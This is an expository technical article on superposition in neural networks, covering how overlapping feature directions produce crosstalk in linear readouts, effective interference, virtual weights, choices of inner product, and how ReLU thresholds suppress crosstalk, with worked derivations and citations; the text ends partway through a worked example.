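# When overlapping features in a neural network interfere with later computation

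## Features, directions and the overlap that superposition forces

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A list of d activations is a vector in a space of d dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, usually describe this vector as a mixture of directions, each representing a different feature. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French" or "this sentence mentions a dog". When the text is French, the vector contains some amount of the French direction, and that amount measures how strongly the property is present.

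Language models appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so if a model gives more than d features their own directions, some of those directions must overlap. A later layer that detects one feature can then pick up part of another, which researchers usually call interference. Whether interference changes what the network goes on to compute depends on which features occur together and on what later layers do with small errors.

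### Features as directions

Write w₁, …, wₙ for the directions of n features and f₁, …, fₙ for their values on some input, with a value of zero for a feature that is absent. The activation vector h is then roughly

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features in this way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) put it in its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition* and gave some reasons to expect it. Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. Under the hypothesis, the step from feature values to activations is linear, but the features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the input.

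There is good evidence that many features are directions, but also evidence that some are not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for film-review sentiment, for the latitude and longitude of places and, in Claude 3 Sonnet, for the Golden Gate Bridge. It also lists counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some place the numbers they add along a spiral. The survey therefore separates a strong version of the hypothesis (all features are directions), which these cases refute, from a weak one (some are), which hardly any result could refute.

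Much also depends on what one counts as a feature. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead had to distinguish the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the idea that each feature has a one-dimensional direction from a stricter idea, in which feature vectors add up and doubling a feature's value means more of the same feature. A direction that encodes the cosine of an angle fits the first idea but not the second, because doubling the cosine gives a value that corresponds to a different angle or to none. The equation above and most of the theory of overlap assume the stricter idea, which is an approximation for real networks.

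### How layers read and write

Most language models today are transformers, in which the vector h is called the residual stream, a term that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer takes linear projections of the stream, computes something from them and adds its output back in. The vector a layer adds when a feature is present is that feature's write direction, wᵢ in the equation. Because each layer adds to the stream, a feature that an early layer wrote is still there for later layers, mixed with everything other layers have written since.

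A later component detects feature i by taking the dot product of h with a vector of its own, the read direction rᵢ. A typical artificial neuron then adds a constant, the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. The simplest is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. A ReLU neuron with a bias of −1 therefore outputs zero unless its dot product exceeds 1.

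The read direction rᵢ need not equal the write direction wᵢ. If two write directions in a plane are 60° apart, a component can still read the first feature without any contribution from the second if its read direction is perpendicular to the second write direction. The angles between write directions therefore do not determine on their own what a component reads, although with more features than dimensions, no set of read directions can remove the interference between every pair at once.

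### From overlap to a downstream effect

Three quantities need separate names because the literature often uses "interference" for more than one of them. Overlap is the dot product of two directions, which equals the cosine of the angle between them when both have length one. It depends only on the directions, so it can be computed without running the network. Crosstalk is the part of a feature's readout, on a particular input, that comes from other active features. Computing it also requires the input's feature values. A downstream effect is a change in a later feature or in the network's output. Finding one generally requires running the rest of the network, often after intervening on the activations.

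Suppose the directions for "French" and "legal document" have a cosine of 0.2, and a neuron reads French along French's own write direction. If the input is an English contract on which "legal document" has the value 3, the readout for French is 0.6, all of it crosstalk because no French is present. If the neuron has a bias of −1, its ReLU outputs zero and the crosstalk goes no further by this route. With no bias, the neuron passes 0.6 to the layers above, which may or may not change their output. On an English recipe, "legal document" is inactive, so this pair produces no crosstalk even though the overlap is still 0.2.

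Overlap between features can cause crosstalk, and crosstalk can affect later computation, but neither always happens. There is no net crosstalk when the overlapping feature is absent, when the read direction is orthogonal to it, or when contributions from several features cancel. When crosstalk does occur, a threshold may remove it or later layers may correct it. Crosstalk can also push a readout towards the right value if the two features tend to occur together.

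Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, base their whole analysis on the first link. They treat overlap as a potential interaction that may or may not occur in the data, and their measure gives a pair of features that are never active on the same input a score of zero, whatever the angle between them. This is sensible, but it leaves out false alarms. Features that never occur together cannot distort each other's values when present, but an active feature can still send a neuron a false signal for an inactive one, as in the contract example. A linear readout alone does not remove this error.

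### Why some overlap is unavoidable

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a way to gain capacity. If the cosines between directions only have to stay below a small fixed value, rather than equal zero, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. However, one active feature then looks like many others being slightly active. This interference does less harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, sparse features shared dimensions.

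Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) note in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a large language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words), as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions. They examined four families of open models and found strong superposition in all of them.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are not enough to establish superposition, because they can occur even when feature directions don't overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features stored along the two axes of a plane. If the arrangement is rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. Overlap is a relation between feature directions and doesn't depend on the neurons' axes.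 Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder can read each feature back to a stated accuracy. Without that condition, anyone could assign a thousand directions to a plane and claim that it represents a thousand features.

How much overlap does superposition force? Take n directions of length one in d dimensions, with n larger than d, and square the overlap of every ordered pair of different directions, so that each pair counts twice. The sum of these squares is at least

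n(n − d)/d.

The proof uses the n × n matrix of dot products, whose entry in row i and column j is the overlap of directions i and j. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they sum to n. Because the directions live in d dimensions, the matrix has rank at most d, so at most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero. The eigenvalues sum to n, the same as the diagonal, and their squares sum to the sum of all the squared entries. The squares of d numbers with a fixed sum add up to the least when the numbers are equal, which here means n/d each. The squared entries therefore sum to at least d × (n/d)² = n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal shows that the squared overlaps between different directions sum to at least n²/d − n = n(n − d)/d.

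Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, reach the bound. Each pair has a cosine of −1/2, so each of the six ordered pairs adds a squared cosine of 1/4, and the total is 1.5. The formula also gives 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so no arrangement of three directions in a plane has a lower total.

Dividing the bound by the number of ordered pairs, n(n − 1), gives the smallest possible average squared cosine, (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), which is close to 1/d when n is much larger than d. In that case, the root-mean-square cosine is at least about 1/√d.

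With n = 20,000 feature directions in d = 1,000 dimensions, the squared cosines between different directions sum to at least 380,000 over about 400 million ordered pairs. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine is therefore at least about 0.031. A cosine of 0.031 corresponds to an angle within two degrees of perpendicular.

### Many small overlaps, and a few large ones

Random directions already reach about this level of overlap. The squared cosine between two of them averages exactly 1/d, so 20,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.032, against a minimum of 0.031. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that, as the dimension grows, the angles between random directions follow a bell curve around 90° whose spread shrinks like 1/√d. Overlap at about this level is therefore no evidence that a network has arranged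 its directions well.

A cosine of 0.03 is usually negligible for a single pair of directions, but each of the 20,000 directions can overlap with 19,999 others. Its squared overlaps with them add up to at least 19 on average, compared with 1 for its squared overlap with itself. Adding more features raises this sum but barely changes the typical cosine. With two million directions in the same 1,000 dimensions, the lower bound on the typical cosine is still only 0.032, but the squared overlaps per direction add up to at least 1,999 on average. Whether a readout still works depends on how many of those features are active at once.

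Some pairs also overlap much more than the average. Under the bell curve, any given one of the 20,000 random directions has a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1 with roughly thirty others. The limit law that Cai and colleagues derived for the closest pair implies a largest cosine of about 0.18, some six times the typical value. Chance alone produces pairs like that, and a trained network may have much closer ones.

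*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives an extreme case in which 1,000 perpendicular directions are each used for twenty features, again making 20,000 features. Each feature has a cosine of 1 with nineteen others and 0 with all the rest, so the squared overlaps sum to 20,000 × 19 = 380,000, exactly the minimum. The average squared overlap is therefore as low as possible, yet it is impossible to tell from the activations which of the twenty features on a shared direction is active. A claim about two particular features must therefore rest on the cosine between them rather than on the average for the whole collection.

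### Estimating the features of a trained network

The calculations so far assume the directions are known. In a trained language model, nobody knows the directions or how many there are, so researchers estimate them from activations. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

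An SAE's encoder computes a value for every dictionary entry by taking the dot product of h with that entry's encoder direction, adding a bias and applying a function, such as a ReLU, that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by that entry's decoder direction and adds up the results, sometimes with a fixed offset. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the sum is close to h while only a few values are nonzero. The encoder directions thus estimate read directions and the decoder directions estimate write directions, and in most SAEs the two can differ.

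*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) used a fairly typical SAE with 65,536 entries, halfway through the 26 layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The SAE keeps the 20 largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero.

SAE dictionaries are further from the minimum possible crosstalk than random sets of directions are. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published sets, 24 of them SAE decoders and the rest weight matrices from a language model. For each set, they computed the lowest average squared crosstalk that any linear readout could achieve and compared it with the theoretical minimum. Random directions came within 0.05% of that minimum, while the published sets all exceeded it by 0.6% to 20%. In one small model, SAEs trained by the same recipe on a randomly initialised copy came closer to the minimum in all ten layers tested. This suggests that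 the excess comes from what the model has learned rather than from fitting an SAE, although the comparison covers only one pair of models.

The features an SAE finds may not be reliable, for several reasons. Costa and Tolooshams cite work in which repeated training runs produced different dictionaries, and Miller and colleagues think it is impossible to find a single canonical dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE with the wrong number of active entries per input learns incorrect features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

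The researcher chooses the number of entries, n, and an SAE can split one of the network's features into several entries. If those entries point in nearly the same direction, their large cosine comes from the SAE, and the network may not contain two overlapping features. This uncertainty affects any experiment that measures overlap between SAE directions, even one that also measures real changes in the network's output.

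## How overlap becomes crosstalk in a linear readout

Once a researcher has the write directions, exactly in a toy model or roughly from an SAE, a short calculation gives the crosstalk in a linear readout. Substituting f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ for the activation vector h in the readout rᵢ·h, and taking the term for feature i out of the sum, gives

rᵢ·h = (rᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (rᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ.

The first term is the signal, which is the feature's own value multiplied by how well its read direction lines up with its write direction. The remaining sum is the crosstalk. Each of its terms multiplies rᵢ·wⱼ, which depends only on the weights, by fⱼ, which changes with the input. Real activations also contain a part ξ that no feature on the list accounts for, so Shi and colleagues include a third term, rᵢ·ξ. For SAE features, ξ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

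### Read directions that differ from write directions

Crosstalk comes from the overlap between one feature's read direction and another feature's write direction. This overlap equals the cosine between the two features' write directions only when those directions have length one and the reader is tied, meaning that it reads each feature along that feature's own write direction.

If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine is 0.6, and a tied reader for feature 1 picks up 0.6 for every unit of feature 2. A reader with r₁ = (1, −0.75) still gets the full value of feature 1, because r₁·w₁ = 1, but gets nothing from feature 2, because r₁·w₂ = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Crosstalk can also occur when the write directions don't overlap. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a reader for feature 1 with r₁ = (1, 0.5) picks up half of feature 2.

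Crosstalk also need not be mutual. The cosine between two write directions is the same in either order, but r₁·w₂ and r₂·w₁ can differ. The "legal document" feature may affect the readout for French even if the French feature has no effect on the readout for "legal document".

Cancelling crosstalk in this way makes the reader longer. The vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so it can pick up 25% more of the unexplained part ξ than a reader of length one. To read one feature at full strength and cancel another whose write direction has cosine ρ with the first feature's, a reader needs a length of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99.

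A reader can also cancel at most d − 1 other features, unless their write directions lie in a lower-dimensional space. The reader consists of d numbers, which must satisfy one condition to keep the signal at full strength and another for each feature it cancels. With 20,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it can cancel 999 of the other 19,999.

Costa and Tolooshams give a formula for readers that remove all crosstalk within one set of active features. Let the columns of W_S be the write directions of the features in the set, and suppose none of them is a combination of the others. The readers are then the columns of

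W_S(W_SᵀW_S)⁻¹.

Multiplying the transpose of this matrix by W_S gives the identity matrix, so each reader receives its own feature at full strength and nothing from the other active ones. But a different set of active features needs different readers, and a network's weights don't change from input to input.

Three feature directions in a plane, 120° apart, illustrate the conflict. A tied reader for feature 1 has a coefficient of −1/2 for each of the other two. A reader that cancels feature 2 and keeps the full signal has a coefficient of −1 for feature 3, twice the tied reader's in magnitude. It reads feature 1 exactly when only features 1 and 2 are active, but does worse than the tied reader when only features 1 and 3 are active. A fixed reader therefore does best when it cancels the features that often occur with its own and accepts crosstalk from those that rarely do. Costa and Tolooshams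 found roughly this pattern in SAEs with separate encoder weights.

Separate read directions help very little if no combination of features is more common than any other. Suppose the n features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. Ideal readers would make the n × n matrix of read–write overlaps equal to the identity, with ones for the signals and zeros for the crosstalk. But the matrix has rank at most d, and Shi and colleagues show that its total squared error relative to the identity is therefore at least n − d. For tied readers of length one, the minimum is n(n − d)/d, the same bound as for the squared overlaps. With 20,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the squared error per feature is at least 0.95 times the feature's variance for the best possible readers and at least 19 times for tied ones.

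The best readers achieve this twentyfold reduction in error by shrinking the signal along with the crosstalk. When the write directions are spread as evenly as possible, the best readers are the tied readers multiplied by d/n, here 1/20. A readout that always outputs zero would do almost as well, with an error of 1.

### How large the sum gets

The last calculation averages over all inputs, and a given feature is absent from the great majority of them. For a single input, the useful comparison is between the spread of the crosstalk around zero and the signal of a feature that is present.

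Suppose that s features other than i are active, each with a value of 1, that the reader has length one, and that the write directions are random. Each overlap rᵢ·wⱼ then averages zero and has an average square of 1/d. The overlaps are independent of each other, so their variances add, and the sum has a variance of s/d. Its standard deviation is

√(s/d).

In 1,000 dimensions, this gives crosstalk of 0.1 for ten active features and 0.22 for fifty, compared with a signal of 1. Halving the crosstalk requires four times as many dimensions or a quarter as many active features.

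The total number of features, n, doesn't appear in the formula. Features absent from the input contribute nothing, so a layer with two million features has no more crosstalk in a given readout than one with 20,000, provided the same number are active. But a larger n means more readouts, and so more chances for one to have unusually large crosstalk. If crosstalk follows a bell curve and fifty features are active, about 1.3% of readouts, or roughly 250 out of 20,000, receive more than 0.5. With ten active features, 0.5 is five standard deviations from the mean, and probably none of the 20,000 readouts reaches it.

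When the active features have different strengths, the standard deviation becomes √(Σⱼ fⱼ²/d). Because the strengths are squared, one feature with a strength of 10 adds as much to the variance as a hundred features with a strength of 1.

The estimate also shows that a linear readout can reconstruct a feature poorly and still carry clear information about it. If ten of 20,000 features are active on each input, a given feature is present on one input in 2,000, and with values of 0 and 1 its variance is about 0.0005. The crosstalk variance in 1,000 dimensions is 0.01, twenty times as much. By variance explained, the usual measure, the tied readout is far worse than always guessing zero. Yet when the feature is present, its signal is ten times the standard deviation of the crosstalk, so a threshold could easily detect it. For this reason, Shi and colleagues warn that a low score for a linear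 probe (a linear readout that a researcher fits to the activations) doesn't show that a feature is absent from the representation.

The weakest assumption is that the active features are unrelated to the readout direction. Features that occur together in text are often related in meaning, and their directions may be related too. Suppose fifty active features each overlap with the readout direction by 0.1 in magnitude. The overlaps typically sum to about 0.7 (0.1 × √50) in magnitude if their signs are random, but to 5 if they are all positive. A bias can subtract the part of this sum that is constant across inputs, but not the part that varies.

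Crosstalk can exceed its typical size. If s features are active, no overlap exceeds μ and no value exceeds 1, the crosstalk of a tied reader is at most sμ. For 20,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, μ is about 0.18, so ten active features can produce crosstalk of at most 1.8, eighteen times the typical 0.1. Few inputs, if any, come near this limit, because all ten features would have to be among the reader's closest neighbours, with matching signs.

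Guaranteeing a small error on every possible combination takes many more dimensions than achieving it on typical ones. For a typical error of ε, the formula gives s/ε² dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that on the order of s² log n/ε² dimensions are enough to guarantee that error for all combinations. They also report that, when s is small compared with n, almost the same quadratic growth in s is necessary, even with separately chosen read directions. With fifty active features and an error of 0.1, s/ε² is 5,000, while s²/ε² is 250,000 before including the logarithm and any constants.

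Both estimates show that a network can store many more features than it can use at the same time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a related distinction between representing features linearly and being able to read them linearly. Even when both are required, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as few are active at once.

### Effective interference

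The √(s/d) estimate treats all features alike. In real data, some pairs are active together constantly and others never. Costa and Tolooshams include this in their measure of effective interference, which multiplies the overlap between two write directions by the product of the two features' values and averages the result over all inputs:

Iᵢⱼ = average of (wᵢ·wⱼ)fᵢfⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ.

Here ρ is the overlap, π is the fraction of inputs on which both features are active, and M is the average product of their values on those inputs. The feature directions have unit length, and feature values are never negative.

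Effective interference comes from expanding the squared length of the reconstructed activation vector, f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ. The expansion has a term fᵢ² for every feature and a term 2(wᵢ·wⱼ)fᵢfⱼ for every pair. Effective interference is the average of a pair's term, without the factor of 2, so it measures what the pair contributes to the squared length beyond what the two features contribute separately.

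Three invented pairs show how much the ranking can differ from a ranking by cosine:

| Pair | Overlap ρ | Both active π | Mean product M | Effective interference I | ρM, when both are active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text, Finnish text | 0.6 | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| Legal document, formal tone | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Chess, poetry | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.001 | 2 |

French and Finnish overlap the most but score zero because they are never active on the same input in this example. The highest score goes to "legal document" and "formal tone", which are active together on one input in twenty, even though they overlap the least.

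"Chess" and "poetry" score only a twentieth as much as "legal document" and "formal tone", although a poem about chess produces more crosstalk than any formal contract. If both features in a pair have a value of 2, a tied reader for "chess" receives 1.0 of crosstalk from "poetry", while a tied reader for "legal document" receives 0.2 from "formal tone". The average hides this difference because the same value of I can come from a weak interaction that happens often or a strong one that happens rarely. Costa and Tolooshams therefore recommend keeping the three factors alongside their product.

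Even the chess and poetry features are active together far more often than most pairs of SAE features would be. If k of p features are active on every input and all sets of k are equally likely, a given pair is active together with probability k(k − 1)/(p(p − 1)). Costa and Tolooshams used 40 active features out of 16,384 for most of their SAEs, which gives about six inputs in a million. The chess and poetry features are active together on one input in 2,000, roughly 86 times as often.

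Unlike a raw dot product, effective interference stays the same when a write direction is doubled in length and the feature's values are halved. It should, because the product of the two is unchanged. Effective interference is proportional to the plain overlap only if the average product of values is the same for every pair, so ranking pairs by cosine alone implicitly assumes this. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so the total for a whole dictionary can be small even when many individual interactions are large.

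Costa and Tolooshams call positive effective interference constructive and negative effective interference destructive, but the words refer only to the length of the summed vector. They state that neither the sign nor the size establishes benefit or harm in later computation. For example, two features 60° apart, each with a value of 1, add up to a vector with a squared length of 3, instead of the 2 it would have if they were orthogonal. Their effective interference is positive, yet the sum may be exactly the vector that the network produced, with no reconstruction error.

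The measure also leaves out read directions. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.6, the reader (1, −0.75) receives nothing from feature 2, however often the two features are active together. When crosstalk reaches a readout, its effect depends on the threshold and the weights that follow, which the formula also omits. A low score doesn't rule out harmful interference either, since the chess and poetry pair could change the output on nearly every input where both are active.

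The score also depends on the dictionary. When an SAE splits a feature into two entries, part of that feature's own contribution is counted as interference between them. Effective interference is best treated as a measure of exposure, meaning how often and how strongly a pair's overlap produces crosstalk.

### Weights that overlap creates between features

Overlap also affects how researchers trace computation between layers. If a matrix B carries activations from one layer to another, each unit of feature j's value in the first layer adds rᵢ·(Bwⱼ) to the readout of feature i in the second. This number is called a virtual weight because the network doesn't store it, and researchers calculate it from the stored weights and the feature directions. When both layers hold more features than dimensions, there are more virtual weights than the stored weights can set independently.

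The toy model of Elhage and colleagues is the simplest case. It compresses n feature values x into d dimensions as h = Wx, then reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The virtual weights from input features to output features form the matrix WᵀW, whose entry (i, j) is the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ between the directions of features i and j. The model only has to copy each feature, which the diagonal entries do. The off-diagonal entries are nonzero because the directions overlap, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such by-products interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

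Their first model had 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature present on 2% of inputs. The 2,000 numbers in W determined all 10,000 virtual weights. If the directions have length one, the bound on squared overlaps implies that the off-diagonal weights have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2, compared with 1 on the diagonal.

Olah and colleagues considered two principled ways to separate useful weights from by-products. The first is to compare the virtual weights with ideal weights, those the model would have if it didn't have to compress its features, and treat the difference as interference. The second is to set a single virtual weight to zero and measure how much the model's loss (its error on the training task) rises. A weight counts as real by this test if removing it makes the loss clearly worse.

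The two definitions can classify the same weight differently. Suppose two features usually occur together, and the overlap between them pushes each readout towards its correct value. An uncompressed model could copy both features perfectly without any weight between them, so the weight counts as interference under the first definition. But removing that weight from the compressed model could increase the loss, in which case it counts as real under the second definition.

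Training a second copy of the model from a different random start gave another way to tell real weights from interference weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. This makes sense because the task determines which weights the model needs, whereas the interference weights depend on which directions the features happened to get. After longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still didn't agree between the copies. Researchers at Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in 2023 in the weights from SAE features to output words in two small language models.

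In the copying task, size alone separates most real weights from by-products, but this may not be true of real models. In the 2023 work, a feature for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) had real and apparently spurious weights of similar size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this with a harder task, in which the model had to compute ReLU(Ax + v) for a sparse random matrix A instead of copying its input. They put 128 features into 16 dimensions and used separate weights for compressing and reading. The real weights and by-products overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. However, they had to do some searching to find settings that produced this overlap, and it didn't persist when they trained the models to convergence.

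Both principled definitions take too much computation for large models. Olah and colleagues report training dictionaries with tens of millions of features, and ten million features in each of two layers give 10¹⁴ virtual weights. They therefore tested four scores that need less computation on the toy model: a weight's size, its average effect, its average effect weighted toward effects on strongly active features, and how often it has any effect. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The scores looked much more promising when judged by how much of the total benefit they preserved than by what fraction of the real weights they found, because many real weights hardly matter. However, the total adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

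Another of their toy models had two sets of 100 features, and only features from one set were active on each input. Virtual weights between the sets varied more than weights within a set, and some were very large and negative. The matrix alone would therefore show strong connections between features whose effective interference is zero because they are never active together.

Olah and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and ask readers to give them low confidence. The results do show, at least in toy models, that sizeable weights between features in a trained network can serve no purpose. A large virtual weight is therefore weak evidence of a functional connection for someone reconstructing a network's computation from its weights. Explaining the network's behavior on a single input is easier, because only the features active on that input can contribute. Olah and colleagues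 cite this as a main reason for Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, which trace how active features lead to a particular output.

### Cosines depend on the choice of inner product

The cosine between write directions also depends on the coordinates used for the activations. Halving the first coordinate of every activation vector changes the earlier write directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) to (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.8), which lowers their cosine from 0.6 to 0.35. Doubling the first coordinate of every reader compensates for the halving, so each readout stays the same and the network computes the same function.

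In general, we can multiply every activation h by any invertible matrix A, and every read direction r by the inverse transpose A⁻ᵀ, without changing the read–write overlaps rᵢ·wⱼ or the crosstalk. The overlaps between write directions, however, change from wᵢ·wⱼ to wᵢ·(AᵀAwⱼ). Changing coordinates therefore has the same effect on these overlaps as changing the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Effective interference can change too, because its factor ρ is an overlap between write directions.

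*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) applies this argument to the last step of a language model. There the model takes the dot product of a vector for the text so far with a vector for each possible next word, and converts the results into probabilities. Transforming the word vectors by A and the text vectors by A⁻ᵀ leaves every probability unchanged. Training depends only on these probabilities, so it doesn't single out an inner product, and there is no obvious reason for ordinary cosines between concept directions to reflect meaning.

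One proposal is to choose an inner product that reflects how concepts relate in meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. For example, changing English to French and changing male to female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not separable. A causal inner product makes the directions of any two separable concepts perpendicular.

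Finding one from the definition would require directions for a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to a whole family of candidates, from which they pick the simplest:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The formula stretches directions along which the word vectors vary little and compresses those along which they vary a lot, so that they vary equally in all directions. Statisticians call this whitening. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for preferring this member of the family.

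Their theory also separates reading from writing. Each concept has a write direction, which changes the output when added to the text vector, and a read direction, in the space of word vectors, which measures the concept. Park and colleagues prove that a concept's write direction is perpendicular to the read direction of every concept separable from it, and that the two directions of a single concept coincide under a causal inner product. In this idealised account, separable concepts have no crosstalk at the output. This can hold for at most d mutually separable concepts, where d is the dimension of the vectors. For n such concepts, the matrix of read–write overlaps has positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its rank is n, which cannot exceed d. The theory thus describes a set of concepts small enough to avoid superposition.

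For the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested, which ranged from verb endings to pairs of languages, the choice of inner product affected which pairs appeared to overlap most. In LLaMA-2 7B, most separable concepts were already close to perpendicular by the ordinary cosine. However, the direction from frequent to infrequent words had large cosines with many unrelated concepts, and these shrank under the causal inner product. The direction from English to French had small ordinary cosines with other language pairs, but the causal inner product showed a strong relation to French–German and French–Spanish. The causal inner product still reflected meaning in Gemma 2B, where ordinary cosines did not reflect it at all.

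*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes nearly everything look perpendicular. Under the methods of a follow-up paper by the same group, words for joy were close to perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a clearly negative cosine. Categories of random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" gave similar results, as did a random, untrained matrix of word vectors. The paper argues that in a space with thousands of dimensions, perpendicularity is informative only if the cosines are clearly smaller than the 1/√d expected by chance.

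This makes near-perpendicular directions much weaker evidence that a model treats two concepts as independent. It is less of a problem for the relations that remain after whitening, such as those between language pairs, since chance would not produce them. The argument about coordinates still holds, because the output probabilities are compatible with many inner products, whether or not whitening is a good choice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) extends this point by treating the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which changes to a representation count as making no difference.

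No inner product can remove superposition. Each one is equivalent to transforming the activations by some matrix A and then taking ordinary cosines, so the lower bound on the squared overlaps still holds once the transformed directions are rescaled to length one. A suitable inner product can make up to d linearly independent directions perpendicular, but other pairs of directions will still overlap.

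Park and colleagues study only the final step. Earlier layers allow less freedom to transform the representation, because most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, using its ordinary length. A general matrix A changes lengths in a way that new read directions cannot undo. Rotations preserve both lengths and cosines, so there is somewhat more reason to treat ordinary cosines as meaningful in these layers.

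## How thresholds remove crosstalk, and when they fail

A linear readout passes all of its crosstalk on to the next step. A neuron also applies a nonlinear function to what it reads, and even a ReLU can remove much of the crosstalk. Elhage and colleagues found evidence for this by training the same small network with and without a ReLU at its output.

### Adding a ReLU to a linear model

The network is the copying model from the previous section. It compresses the values f of n features into d dimensions, then reconstructs them as WᵀWf + b in the linear version and ReLU(WᵀWf + b) in the ReLU version. The columns of W therefore serve as both write and read directions. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduces the squared error on every feature, present or absent, with more weight on important features.

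With 20 features and five dimensions, the linear version learned the five most important features and did not represent the other fifteen, however sparse the features were. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, the ReLU version stored more than five, at first by pointing pairs of features in opposite directions.

Sorting the inputs by the number of active features helps to explain the difference. If Lₖ is the total error over the different sets of k active features, the average loss is

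SⁿL₀ + (1 − S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + … + (1 − S)ⁿLₙ.

With five features, each present on 5% of inputs, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one and 2% have more. An input with no active feature produces an error only if a bias is positive, so training depends mostly on inputs with one active feature.

Suppose that only feature j is active. Before the ReLU, the readout of an inactive feature i is then (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ, and the correct output is zero. If the overlap wᵢ·wⱼ is negative and the bias bᵢ is zero, the ReLU returns zero. Negative crosstalk onto an inactive feature therefore causes no error, however large it is, while in the linear version its square is added to the loss.

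Positive crosstalk passes through the ReLU unless a negative bias pulls it below zero. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) therefore calls positive overlaps "harmful interference". A bias of −β removes crosstalk of up to β, but it also subtracts β from the signal of a feature that is present. The network can compensate by making its directions longer. A lone feature with value f and a direction of length ℓ has the readout ℓ²f − β, which is correct for f = 1 if ℓ² = 1 + β. Smaller values still come out too low, and any value below β/(1 + β) disappears.

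The best bias therefore balances removing crosstalk against losing weak features. Elhage and colleagues found that five equally important features in a plane form a regular pentagon when each is present on 5% of inputs. Each direction has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. With directions of length one, no bias and one active feature, the squared errors of the five readouts sum to 0.064 on average, all of it from the neighbours. A bias of −0.45, with the squared length ℓ² raised to 1.45, removes the crosstalk and halves the error to 0.032. The remaining error is all on the active feature, which now reads as zero if its value is below 0.31. A bias of −0.25 with ℓ² = 1.3 lets some crosstalk through but halves the error again, to 0.016. The trained networks also had a slight negative bias and longer directions that made up for it.

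### Two arrangements worked by hand

Three directions in a plane, 120° apart, need no bias because the overlap between each pair is −1/2. Before the ReLU, the readout of feature 1 is f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2, and the other two readouts have the same form.

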